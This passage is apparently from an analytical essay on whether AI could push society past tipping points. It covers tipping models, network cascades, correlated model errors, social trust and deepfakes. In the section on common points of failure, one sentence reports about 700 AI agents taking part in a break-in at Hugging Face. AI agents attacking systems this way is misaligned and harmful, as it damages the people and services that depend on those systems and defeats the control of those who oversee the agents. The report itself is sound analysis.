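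In the grid model, a blackout doesn't happen if demand falls back quickly enough. In some other models, reversing a change too fast causes a collapse that a gradual reversal would avoid. For example, a government might do more damage by suddenly banning an AI system that hospitals rely on than by phasing it out. Ritchie and colleagues stress that their models are idealised and show what could happen, not how likely it is.

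Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, distinguish irreversible tipping, in which the system ends up in another stable state, from reversible tipping, in which it moves far from its stable state and then returns. Only the irreversible kind would support Kasirzadeh's premise that society does not recover. They also show that a system can tip even if conditions change much more slowly than it recovers, provided a small change in conditions moves its stable state a long way. Voice cloning may be an example, since a modest technical improvement that makes a cloned voice convincing could force a bank to replace its whole system for identifying customers by phone.

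Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, include adaptation in their model. Each system is suited to particular conditions and adapts towards the actual ones at its own rate. Under steady change, the mismatch between the two settles at the rate of change divided by the adaptation rate, and the healthy state disappears if the mismatch exceeds 1. When conditions change at a rate of 0.7, a system with an adaptation rate of 1 can keep up, with a mismatch of 0.7, but one with an adaptation rate of 0.5 collapses because its mismatch would reach 1.4.

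They then connect many such systems in a network, in which healthy neighbours help one another adapt. A member with half the average number of connections adapts at half the average rate, so it tips early. Better-connected members tip later, after the neighbours that supported them have tipped. Similarly, small towns with few links to universities and other employers might be the first to fail to adapt to automation, and the cities that depend on them might suffer afterwards. But Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that connections can also spread shocks, in which case the best-connected members might tip first.

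Their social examples include online opinion that moves faster than bureaucracies and AI development that outpaces governance "by many orders of magnitude". They don't measure these speeds, and they admit that researchers have seldom collected the data on both conditions and outcomes needed for a test.

### How much slowing down helps

A study of ecosystems suggests that slowing a change moderately may do almost nothing to prevent collapse. In *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023) simulated ten real networks of plants and pollinators while the pollinators' rate of decline rose from one level to another. For each network, they chose 100,000 random starting states from which every species would survive under constant conditions, then counted how many led to extinction when conditions changed. The share rose steeply as soon as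 the rate of change exceeded zero, then levelled off. They concluded that slowing the change may not prevent collapse unless the rate is "practically zero".

Their own formula gives a more encouraging picture. If T is the time over which the change takes place, it comes to

probability of collapse = B × e^(−C × T)

For the network from the United States, B is 0.55 and C is 0.19. If the whole change takes 0.17 time units, the probability of collapse is 53 percent. Slowing the change tenfold, to 1.7 units, reduces this only to 40 percent, but another tenfold slowing, to 17 units, reduces it to 2 percent. In this formula, every extra 3.6 units of time halves the risk. "Practically zero" means slow compared with the ecosystem's own pace, which may still be fast in calendar time.

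The steep rise also depends on the starting states, many of which lie far from the healthy equilibrium. Panahi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that real ecosystems are often far from equilibrium. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that a system has a single critical rate if it starts in a steady state, but a range of critical rates if it normally moves in cycles or chaotically. Societies have business cycles and elections, so they seem unlikely to have a single critical rate. For example, a change that is safe during a boom might be dangerous during a recession.

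### What would play each part in society

In the first equation, L could stand for what AI allows people to do. The stable level would then be the laws, skills and procedures that suit those abilities, and x would be the ones actually in use. The lag is the difference between the two. Few people would deny that such lags exist. Some schools, for example, still set essays that a chatbot can write.

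The edge is much harder to identify. For a society to tip, catching up must become more difficult once the lag is large. For example, a regulator that is slightly behind can hire experts and revise its rules, but one that is far behind might lose its experts to the companies it oversees, and those companies may by then have built profitable businesses that new rules would destroy. If the regulator's effort instead grows in proportion to its lag, doubling the pace of change only doubles the lag, which could be harmful but would not cause the society to tip.

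One relevant speed that can be measured is the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days for tasks that a model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest pace is uncertain.

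Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every four months, it would quadruple in eight.

Legislation can be slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, and those for a second group of systems a year later. An amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for the first group will therefore apply more than six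 and a half years after the proposal. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow sixteenfold during the first group's 16-month postponement.

These comparisons do not show that the rate of change exceeds a critical rate. The figures have different units, and a doubling of task length does not double the number of laws that need rewriting. Some rules, such as the ban on fraud, need no change when a new tool appears.

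### Whether AI is arriving too fast

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) treats the speed of AI progress as a danger in itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does the same in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He also writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which would mean the rate of change is increasing.

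The worked example gives this position some support. Near the critical rate, a small slowdown delays the crossing substantially. Reducing v from 1.2 to 1.1 delays it from 5.1 to 8.0 time units, and reducing v to just below 1 prevents it altogether. But this helps only near the critical rate. If v is 0.5, slowing down adds a little safety and delays any benefits of the change.

Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think the pace that matters is much slower. *Lab vs. Life*, an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, quotes their claim that AI's transformative effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades". In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: the invention of new methods, their development into products, and the spread of those products through society. He sees a large gap between models and products and warns that tests of models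 do not show whether products are useful. METR's figures concern the first stage, while schools and labour ministries mostly have to cope with the last.

Electricity is a good precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained little productivity from electric motors until about forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

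The argument also helps the optimists, because unprepared institutions may slow the change down. This happens if hospitals, for example, wait for safety approval, insurance and trained staff before using AI. The equation leaves this effect out, since L rises at the same rate however badly the system is coping. If v instead starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.3 for every unit of lag, the system no longer escapes. Its lag settles at 0.8, where the pace of change has dropped to 0.96 and the system can match it. Vasconcelos and colleagues define outside conditions as something the system cannot affect, which is reasonable for a town facing a heatwave but less so for a profession deciding whether to use AI.

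Slow diffusion protects an institution most when the institution itself is adopting the technology. A bank can take ten years to introduce AI, but criminals can use AI against the bank without waiting for its approval. Propagandists can likewise use AI to target voters who have not adopted it themselves. Slow diffusion is therefore a strong reason to expect workplaces to have time to adapt, but a much weaker one when the harm comes from outsiders.

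We also can't infer from slow diffusion how disruptive the change will eventually be. In her Substack post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that effects could be gradual at first and still differ fundamentally from those of earlier technologies. What counts as slow also depends on the institution. Twenty years is ample time to revise a tax form but may not be enough for the teaching workforce to turn over, since a teacher who trained before ChatGPT may still be working in 2060.

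### Whether institutions have a fixed speed

Institutions can move much faster than usual in an emergency, so a technology that keeps accelerating will not necessarily outrun them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and by 3 October the US Congress had approved a 700-billion-dollar rescue programme. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, EU governments agreed within eight days on temporary protection for refugees.

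The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, but only about eight months to pass the law postponing the Act's duties. The later law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

These cases are partly misleading about how fast institutions can adapt, because spending money or moving a deadline is easier than designing new rules. Congress did not pass its main reform of financial regulation until July 2010, almost two years after Lehman's failure. Much of the speed in a crisis also comes from slow preparation beforehand. EU governments could act so quickly for Ukrainians because a 2001 law, never used before, already set out the procedure.

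An emergency response also has to start early enough. In the worked example, doubling the system's catch-up speed would raise the critical rate from 1 to 2, enough to cope with change at 1.2. But the effort would have to begin before the lag reached 1.63, which happens after about 4.7 time units. Waiting until the system crossed the edge, at 5.1, would be too late. A bank failure is obvious within hours, but the many small harms in Kasirzadeh's account might never seem urgent enough for a government to launch an emergency response.

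### The search for a critical rate

Nobody appears to have measured a critical rate for any social institution. The nearest attempt is *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017), in which the physicist Claudius Gros models a democracy where policy follows voters' values after a delay set by the electoral cycle. If values change quickly, politicians respond to opinions that voters no longer hold, and their corrections start to overshoot. Gros estimates that instability could begin once voters' values change on a timescale shorter than about 7 to 15 months.

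This is a rough calculation from a model of a slightly different problem. In Gros's model, democracy becomes unstable because it corrects itself too late, not because it falls behind a moving stable state. There is also little evidence about how fast political values change. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) finds that the charts have sped up and suggests that politics may have too. But people can change their taste in music quickly and still vote for the same party all their lives, so faster charts are weak evidence of faster political change.

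*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) proposes that future research measure "governance latency", the delay between a problem appearing and institutions being able to respond effectively. Researchers could start with one kind of harm, such as fraud using cloned voices, and record when each new version appeared and when most banks had an effective defence. A constant delay would suggest banks were keeping pace. If the delay grew as new versions arrived faster, that would be the first real sign of an institution becoming less able to catch up.

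## How failures spread between interdependent subsystems

Kasirzadeh's third premise is that weakness in one subsystem makes others more vulnerable. A bank that fights voice-cloning fraud, for example, relies on telephone companies, courts and the power supply. The models so far have mostly treated each institution separately. Network scientists have studied an extreme version of this dependence, in which parts of one network cannot work at all without parts of another.

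### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled pairs of networks such as a power grid and the computers that control it. *Nature* published the work in 2010. Each network consists of nodes, such as power stations or computers, joined at random by links. Every power station needs one particular computer for its instructions, and that computer needs the station for electricity. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to its own network's core, the largest group of nodes still linked together. A failure then spreads as follows:

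1. Some power stations fail, and the computers they supply go down with them.
2. The gaps cut other stations off from the core of the grid. These stop working too, along with their computers.
3. The missing computers cut others off from the core of the communication network, which shuts down more power stations.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more nodes fail or no core is left.

Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and μ the share of all nodes that end up in the core. For a single network, μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ)), where the bracket is the chance that a surviving node has a connection to the core. With two interdependent networks a node needs that connection in both, so the bracket is squared:

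μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ))²

Because of the square, interdependent networks collapse after smaller losses than a single network does. A single network keeps a core as long as p, the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, is above 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, it can lose almost 75 percent of its nodes. Two interdependent networks with the same number of links need p to be above 2.4554/k, or about 61 percent, so they collapse after an initial loss of about 39 percent.

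| Nodes lost at the start | Core of a single network | Shared core of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | none |
| 70% | 9% | none |
| 75% | none | none |

The single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair's core still contains 31 percent of nodes at the threshold and then disappears entirely. The collapse can also appear to be stopping. When 40 percent of nodes fail, the core shrinks to 53 percent in the first round, then to 43, 39, 36 and 34 percent in the next four. The losses fall to about 1.4 percentage points a round before they grow again, and the core disappears in the fifteenth round.

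A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well, because they seldom hit a hub. In the paired model, however, Buldyrev and colleagues found that networks with hubs were more fragile than those without, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off.

### How much dependence it takes

Few real networks depend on each other completely. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models a pair in which only some nodes depend on a node in the other network. With strong dependence the collapse was still abrupt, but with weak dependence the core shrank gradually to nothing, although failures still passed back and forth. For two similar random networks, *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (Bashan, Berezin and colleagues, 2012) reports that collapse is abrupt when the fraction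 of dependent nodes exceeds 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, this threshold is half of the nodes.

Their main and more worrying finding was that any dependence at all made the collapse abrupt in networks laid out like a street grid, where nodes link only to their neighbours. They also studied these networks because power lines and cables mostly join places that are close together. But they let each node's partner in the other network be anywhere on the map, which seems unrealistic for a power station and its control equipment.

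More fundamentally, these models leave out the benefits of linking the two networks. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues used data on the Polish power grid to simulate how electricity actually flows in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014). When a line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may be hundreds of miles away, and can overload them. With a communication network, operators can see the overload and may cut demand in time to stop the cascade. In two of three versions of the model, connecting more power stations to that network made blackouts smaller. It made them worse only when losing a communication node immediately shut down the connected power station, which good engineering tries to prevent.

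Korkali and colleagues have the better model of a power grid, and their result should make us cautious about expecting abrupt collapse in societies. A local court keeps hearing cases even if it loses contact with the national court system, and a company whose supplier fails can often find another. The danger is greatest where a part cannot replace what it depends on and cannot work even briefly without it.

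### Tipping that spreads, and tipping that skips

Economies and political systems don't consist of neatly paired nodes. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014), in *Coupled catastrophes*, describe each subsystem as a whole, using the earlier equation with two stable states and adding the influence of another subsystem. Suppose x is the health of the economy and y the health of politics. Then

dy/dt = r + y − y³ + sx

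where r is the outside conditions for politics and s is how strongly the economy affects it. A healthy economy supports politics, and a failed one drags it down.

If s = 0.2, conditions for politics worsen by only 0.08 as the economy declines from 1 to its tipping edge at 0.58, then by another 0.35 when the economy drops to −1.15. If politics has an r of −0.2, its total conditions go from −0.08 just before the economy collapses to −0.43 just after. That is past the threshold of −0.385, so politics collapses as well. It would have survived with a weaker link to the economy or better conditions of its own. In this model, weakness spreads before any collapse, as Kasirzadeh's premise requires, but an outright failure does much more damage.

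A collapse can also spread through a subsystem that does not itself collapse. Suppose r for politics is −0.1, so that the economy's collapse lowers the health of politics only from 1.01 to 0.75. If the information environment depends on politics to the same degree, its conditions worsen by about 0.05. That is enough to tip it if it was already very close to its threshold, even though politics has not collapsed. An official who watched only for collapses might conclude that the crisis had stopped at politics.

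Brummitt and colleagues looked for both patterns in the Arab Spring, the protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010. Eleven of 20 countries with protests bordered one where protests had started earlier, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. They also found ten cases in which protests seemed to skip a country, such as by spreading from Egypt to Bahrain without first breaking out in Saudi Arabia. The protest network had more of these skips than 93 percent of randomised versions, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

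The links between countries came from lists of the top five countries where each country's people had Facebook friends. The lists dated from 2012, after the protests. Nobody measured how close any government was to a threshold. A common cause could also explain some of the timing, since protests tended to start earlier where unemployment was higher. Brummitt and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial and their model two steps removed from reality.

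### Banks that hid one another's weakness

Finance offers better evidence, because contracts record who owes what to whom. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) reports an estimate that 23 percent of the assets of American bank holding companies, and 48 percent of their liabilities, come from within the US financial system. A default can therefore spread from bank to bank. The default itself only transfers a loss, but each bankruptcy adds further costs, and forced sales lower the price of assets that other banks hold.

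*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows mathematically that whether more links make banks safer depends on the size of the shock. For example, one of ten banks might go bankrupt and leave 45 units of debt unpaid, when each of the others can absorb a loss of 10. If it borrowed equally from all nine, they lose 5 each and survive. But if the banks form two separate groups of five, the other four in its group lose about 11 each and fail.

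If the unpaid debt is instead 180, the other nine banks in the fully connected system lose 20 each and all of them fail. With two groups, four fail and the other five lose nothing, because the four banks' depositors and other outside creditors bear the rest of the loss. The fully connected system withstands any loss up to 90 and fails all at once above that, so its safety record would be excellent until it collapsed.

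Vredenburgh uses the banking system as her main example of accumulative risk. In her account, decades of deregulation let banks run down the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system still withstood shocks. As a result, the small failures that would have prompted stricter rules never happened. Reserves kept falling until the system reached a tipping point, and a triggering event then exposed the weakness of many banks at once.

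Suppose each of the same ten banks holds 10 units of cash, and customers suddenly withdraw 30 from one of them. It borrows the missing 20 from the others. If every bank cuts its reserves to 5, or even to 3, the banks can still cover the withdrawal together, and none fails. At 2.9, they have only 29 units between them, and the same withdrawal brings down a bank.

History supports this only in part. No federally insured American bank failed between June 2004 and February 2007, just before the crisis, which fits her account well. But more than 1,000 savings and loan associations had failed between 1986 and 1995, and Congress tightened the rules in response. Small failures had therefore occurred, but regulators later forgot or discounted the lesson. A shortage of cash was also only part of the problem, since banks had borrowed too much for short periods and had too little capital to absorb losses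 on mortgages.

The example still makes Kasirzadeh's hypothesis much more concrete. It has a slow variable, a mechanism that hid its decline, and a shock that did far more damage than its size suggested. It also gives reason to doubt that AI accidents will always prompt governments to act in time. Vredenburgh recommends testing the whole system in advance, as central banks have done with stress tests since the crisis. Her example does not support the premise about permanent collapse, because the banking system recovered with public help.

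### Four ways one harm could worsen another

Outside finance, the links between subsystems are harder to measure. Bales supports his INTERACTION claim with four ways AI could weaken society's capacity to respond.

**A damaged social contract.** If AI raises unemployment and inequality, more people may compete for a limited number of elite positions. Those who fail can become leaders of a discontented public, and the resulting conflict weakens the state. Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Inequality and unrest have often occurred together, but wars and bad harvests have caused both, so it is hard to tell how much inequality contributes. AI's effect on jobs is also uncertain, and Bales acknowledges that new tasks and higher productivity could make up for the jobs AI replaces, perhaps after a painful transition.

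The evidence is strongest for failures that spread by exhausting shared capacity. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British health system had little spare capacity at peak times, and patients with other illnesses waited longer. The same could happen to an agency that can investigate 100 cases a month. If AI causes 60 cases of fraud or 60 cyberattacks a month, the agency can cope. If it causes both, the backlog grows by 20 cases every month. This is a real threshold, although the government can raise it by hiring more investigators.

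AI harms would have to be frequent or very large to have this effect. Bales mentions WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that cost the British health service £92 million, less than a thousandth of its annual budget. Different harms also fall partly on different institutions, whereas COVID-19 patients went to the same hospitals.

**Elite inaction.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they may not notice the harms or have much reason to prevent them. Bales cites Jared Diamond's claim that insulated elites contributed to past collapses. This is probably the weakest of the four, because Diamond's account of those collapses is disputed. *Questioning Collapse*, the book by archaeologists and historians discussed earlier, was largely a reply to him. Wealth also offers poor protection against some of these harms, such as a cyberattack on a stock exchange, which would hurt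 shareholders first.

**Degraded information.** People who believe different things, or who distrust every source, may be unable to agree on what the problem is. When Bales wrote, studies found AI-generated text roughly as persuasive as human writing. Hackenburg and colleagues have since reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This makes it more plausible that AI could mislead people on a large scale, but it doesn't show that a misled public would be less able to deal with other crises. The response to a cyberattack, for example, depends more on engineers than on public agreement.

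Bales concedes in two footnotes that harms can also reduce one another and that AI could make governments more capable. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other kinds of harm. He sets both possibilities aside, which is reasonable for a warning but leaves it unknown whether they outweigh the effects he warns about. Together, his first concession and Vredenburgh's example suggest that damage is particularly dangerous when it weakens the capacity to respond without causing an obvious disaster, because harms that everyone can see are the most likely to provoke a useful response.

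### AI as a common point of failure

Subsystems can also fail together without one failure causing another. Jackson and Pernoud distinguish a default that spreads through contracts from losses that hit many banks because they hold the same investments. AI could create a similar shared weakness if banks, hospitals and ministries all relied on the same few models.

Suppose five banks each have a system that misses 1 percent of fraud attempts. If the errors are independent, a trick that fools one bank will also fool the other four only once in 100 million cases. If all five use the same model, a trick that fools one will fool them all every time. Each bank's own miss rate is still 1 percent, so none has a strong reason to change.

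Buying models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four possible answers, random errors would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. These were mostly exam questions, so the figure may not apply to fraud detection or medical diagnosis, but the result counts against assuming that a second model provides an independent check.

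Competing AI services can also fail together because they share a supplier. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed on the same morning. TechCrunch suggested in *AI apocalypse?* (2024) that users locked out of ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, though it did not establish the cause. If so, rival services would have enough spare capacity to absorb the users displaced by a small outage, but a large outage would spread, much as in the banking model.

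Both outages were brief and did little lasting damage. An outage would matter more in a hospital that had stopped training staff to work without AI, because the hospital would lack a backup, like a control computer without a battery. A shared error could be worse than an outage, because the service keeps running and people go on trusting it.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data that many AI developers use. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, and a US senator opened an inquiry, but the break-in does not appear to have caused a chain of failures among the companies that rely on Hugging Face. That is mildly reassuring about how far such a shock spreads. However, Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and undetected tampering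 with a widely used model would have been a much harder test.

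## Whether social trust has a tipping point

Kasirzadeh names networks of social trust among the systems that AI could weaken. Trust is a good place to look for a threshold because it seems to reinforce itself. People who expect strangers to be honest deal with them more often, and people may behave more honestly when others trust them. Most of the research concerns *generalized trust*, the belief that most people, strangers included, can be trusted.

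### How high and low trust could both last

In 1997, a senior Russian tax official tried to explain to the Swedish political scientist Bo Rothstein why Russians paid only 28 percent of the taxes they owed, when Swedes paid 98 percent. The official's answer, which Rothstein recalls in *Trust, social dilemmas, and the strategic construction of collective memories*, was that most Russians would have paid if they had believed that other people were paying and that officials weren't stealing the money. In *Social traps and the problem of trust*, Rothstein calls such a situation a social trap, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but nobody does because nobody expects the others to. The obvious remedy, stricter punishment, requires honest judges and police, who face the same choice as everyone else.

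Suppose that trusting a stranger gains 1 if he is honest and loses 2 if he isn't. If a share h of strangers is honest, the average result is h − 2(1 − h), so trusting strangers is worthwhile only when more than two thirds are honest. Suppose also that honesty rises linearly with trust, from 40 percent of people when nobody trusts strangers to 90 percent when everybody does. High and low trust can then both sustain themselves, because 90 percent is above the two-thirds threshold and 40 percent is below it. The tipping point is where about 53 percent of people trust strangers.

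The real requirement may be stricter. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* describes experiments in which Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser let people choose between a safe payment and trusting another player. Bohnet argues that people treat a risk from another person very differently from a risk from nature, and many want better odds before they risk betrayal.

Suppose some strangers are AI impersonators, such as cloned voices or fake profiles, and trusting one always loses 2. If 10 percent of encounters are fake, the required honesty among real people rises from 67 to 74 percent (0.667 ÷ 0.9). If more than a third are fake, trusting strangers loses on average even if every real person is honest. In this example, at most 90 percent of real people are honest, so high trust fails when 26 percent of encounters are fake. Removing the fakes afterwards doesn't restore trust, because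 low trust keeps honesty at 40 percent, below the required 67 percent. The model has two stable states and hysteresis, like the earlier model of institutions.

### Checks and differences between people

People can also verify whom they are dealing with, for example by hanging up and calling the bank's own number. Suppose 30 percent of encounters are fake and a check catches four fifths of the fakes. Trusting then loses 0.11 per encounter on average without the check and gains 0.37 with it, minus the time and money spent on checking. If checking took no time or money, high trust could survive until 64 percent of encounters were fake. People would probably check more as fakes became more common, so much of the damage would be a gradual rise in the time and money spent on checking.

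Differences between people matter even more. Someone transferring her savings needs far more assurance than someone lending a neighbour a ladder. Suppose the honesty people require is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and everything else stays the same. The table compares this society with the first one when both start with high trust.

| Encounters that are fake | Share who trust, if everyone requires 67% honesty | Share who trust, if requirements differ |
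|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 10% | 100% | 65% |
| 20% | 100% | 53% |
| 30% | 0% | 43% |
| back to 0% | 0% | 80% |

In the mixed society, trust starts falling immediately but never drops suddenly, and it returns when the fakes disappear. Each loss of trust causes a further loss at most half as large, so the effect fades. This requires people to differ enough in how much honesty they require. If everyone required between 55 and 80 percent honesty, the society would again have two stable states.

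*Equilibrium trust* (Anderlini and Terlizzese, 2017) presents a model in which social trust may or may not have a tipping point. Two things deter people from cheating: their own conscience and a social norm that is stronger when fewer people cheat. Suppose the two count equally, and conscience, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 for 60 percent of people and 0.1 for the rest. A society without cheating can last, and so can one where 40 percent cheat. If the weaker consciences rise to 0.3, only the society without cheating can last.

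The model also suggests a test. If two societies are alike except that one is stuck in the low-trust state, the more trusting society should make smaller deals, because a large deal would tempt too many people to cheat. If deals are larger where trust is higher, the societies must differ in some other way. Finding smaller deals where trust is higher would not show that the societies are otherwise alike, since other differences could also produce that result.

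### Slow curves in the surveys

If social trust has a tipping point, trust should change little while conditions slowly worsen, then drop abruptly and stay low. American survey results look different. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46 percent of adults said most people can be trusted in 1972 and 34 percent in 2018, an average decline of about a quarter of a percentage point a year. A poll in 2023–24 also found 34 percent.

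Each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before, which helps explain why trust has fallen so gradually. If a fiftieth of adults die each year and young people who are 13 points less trusting take their place, average trust falls at roughly the American rate. Such slow replacement makes a sudden collapse less likely, but it also delays warning. If AI made today's children much less trusting, the national average would take decades to show the full effect.

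Silver and colleagues also compared the answers of more than 4,000 people in March 2020 and February 2025, a period that included most of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trust hardly changed overall, because 14 percent of people gained it and 11 percent lost it. People who weren't living comfortably were more likely to lose trust, so an AI-driven loss of jobs might lower trust, but this result gives no reason to expect a sudden drop.

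In Denmark, by contrast, Kim Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen found that trust rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 79 percent in 2009, about one percentage point a year. They attribute the rise to factors such as better education and growing trust in institutions. A country can evidently become much more trusting without a sudden shift from one state to another.

Russia may have had the most abrupt national change in trust. In the World Values Survey, trust there fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 24 percent in 1995, and it has stayed low since. That looks more like tipping, but the Soviet state and much of the economy collapsed between the two surveys, and a shock that large could lower trust even in a society without a threshold. The lack of recovery doesn't demonstrate hysteresis, because conditions didn't return to those of 1990 either. With only two surveys, nobody can tell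 whether trust fell suddenly or steadily over the five years.

Countries also span a range of trust levels rather than falling neatly into a trusting group and a distrustful one. In recent rounds of the same survey, the share of respondents who trust most people ranged from under 5 percent in Colombia to over 70 percent in Norway, with many countries in between. But national averages could hide thresholds in particular towns or markets, just as an average over ten lakes can hide ten separate collapses.

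Low trust can last for generations. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon's *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011) found that, more than a century after the slave trades ended, members of ethnic groups that had lost more people to them had less trust in relatives, neighbours and local councils. A social trap could explain this, but so could upbringing. If children inherited 80 percent of their parents' shortfall in trust, a third of it would remain after five generations, even though it shrank with each one. Nunn and Wantchekon estimated a smooth relationship between past losses and present trust, so their results can't show whether trust drops abruptly beyond some level of loss.

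Rothstein thinks that fair and effective courts and police can create trust, because they make it harder to get away with cheating. If so, AI could damage trust indirectly by weakening those institutions. The 1996 Swedish survey he cites, with 1,760 respondents, only weakly supports his view. Trust in other people correlated more strongly with confidence in the police and the courts than with confidence in any of the other 11 institutions in the survey, but the correlation was just 0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation. He acknowledges that it is hard to establish which causes which.

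### A tipping point in conventions

Researchers have found a clear tipping point in a different kind of social behaviour, the adoption of conventions. Damon Centola and colleagues, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), studied 194 people in ten online groups. Members met in changing pairs and earned money if they both suggested the same name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a committed minority that always used a different one. Minorities of less than about 25 percent failed to change the convention. Larger ones usually won over most or all of the group, and in one case a single extra person was enough to change the outcome.

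This is good evidence that human groups can tip, but the 25 percent figure doesn't carry over to trust. In the naming game, nobody gains from keeping an unpopular name, and both players see immediately whether they have matched. In matters of trust, however, a cheat profits because others are honest, and a victim may learn of the fraud months later or never. People who insist on trusting strangers in a dishonest society lose money nearly every time, so a committed minority would find it hard to hold out long enough to change anything.

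Someone could cheaply use AI accounts to create a committed minority in an online group, which would endanger conventions such as which words or topics are acceptable. It is much less clear that such accounts could change whether people trust their neighbours.

### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

Most experiments on AI and trust concern deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images made with AI. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) found that participants accepted about 27 percent of manipulated clips as authentic. The outcome of the trust game depends on how many encounters are fake as well as how often people fall for them. If 5 percent of clips were fake and viewers accepted 27 percent of those, successful fakes would make up only about 1.4 percent of the clips they saw. A criminal who targets one victim with a relative's cloned voice may do far better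 than this average.

Deepfakes can also do harm without fully deceiving people. The review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) cites a study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick in which exposure to a deepfake lowered trust in news even among people it did not completely mislead. When the Princess of Wales announced her cancer diagnosis in a genuine video in March 2024, some social media users claimed it was a deepfake.

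The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage this gives dishonest people the *liar's dividend*. Someone caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who claims that a video of his unlawful order contains a cloned voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, he may delay the trial and force the prosecution to pay for experts.

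*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the dividend as the chance that a recording is fake after it has passed a check. Suppose 90 of 100 recordings are genuine, and a detector flags 80 percent of fakes but also 10 percent of genuine recordings. Then 81 genuine recordings and 2 fakes pass, so the dividend is 2 ÷ 83, or about 2 percent. Now suppose cameras add an unforgeable digital signature to 80 of the genuine recordings. The dividend on those falls to zero, but the unsigned recordings are now 10 genuine ones and 10 fakes, so the dividend on an unsigned recording that passes rises to about 18 percent. Signatures would therefore protect most evidence but make it easier to dismiss a bystander's video from an old phone.

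Emilio Ferrara's *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that cheap synthetic content changes the balance between trust and verification. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that he expects societies to respond by rationally discounting all digital evidence. But a rational viewer would discount an unsigned clip from an unknown account heavily and a signed one hardly at all, and trust in recordings as a whole would decline gradually as fakes became more common.

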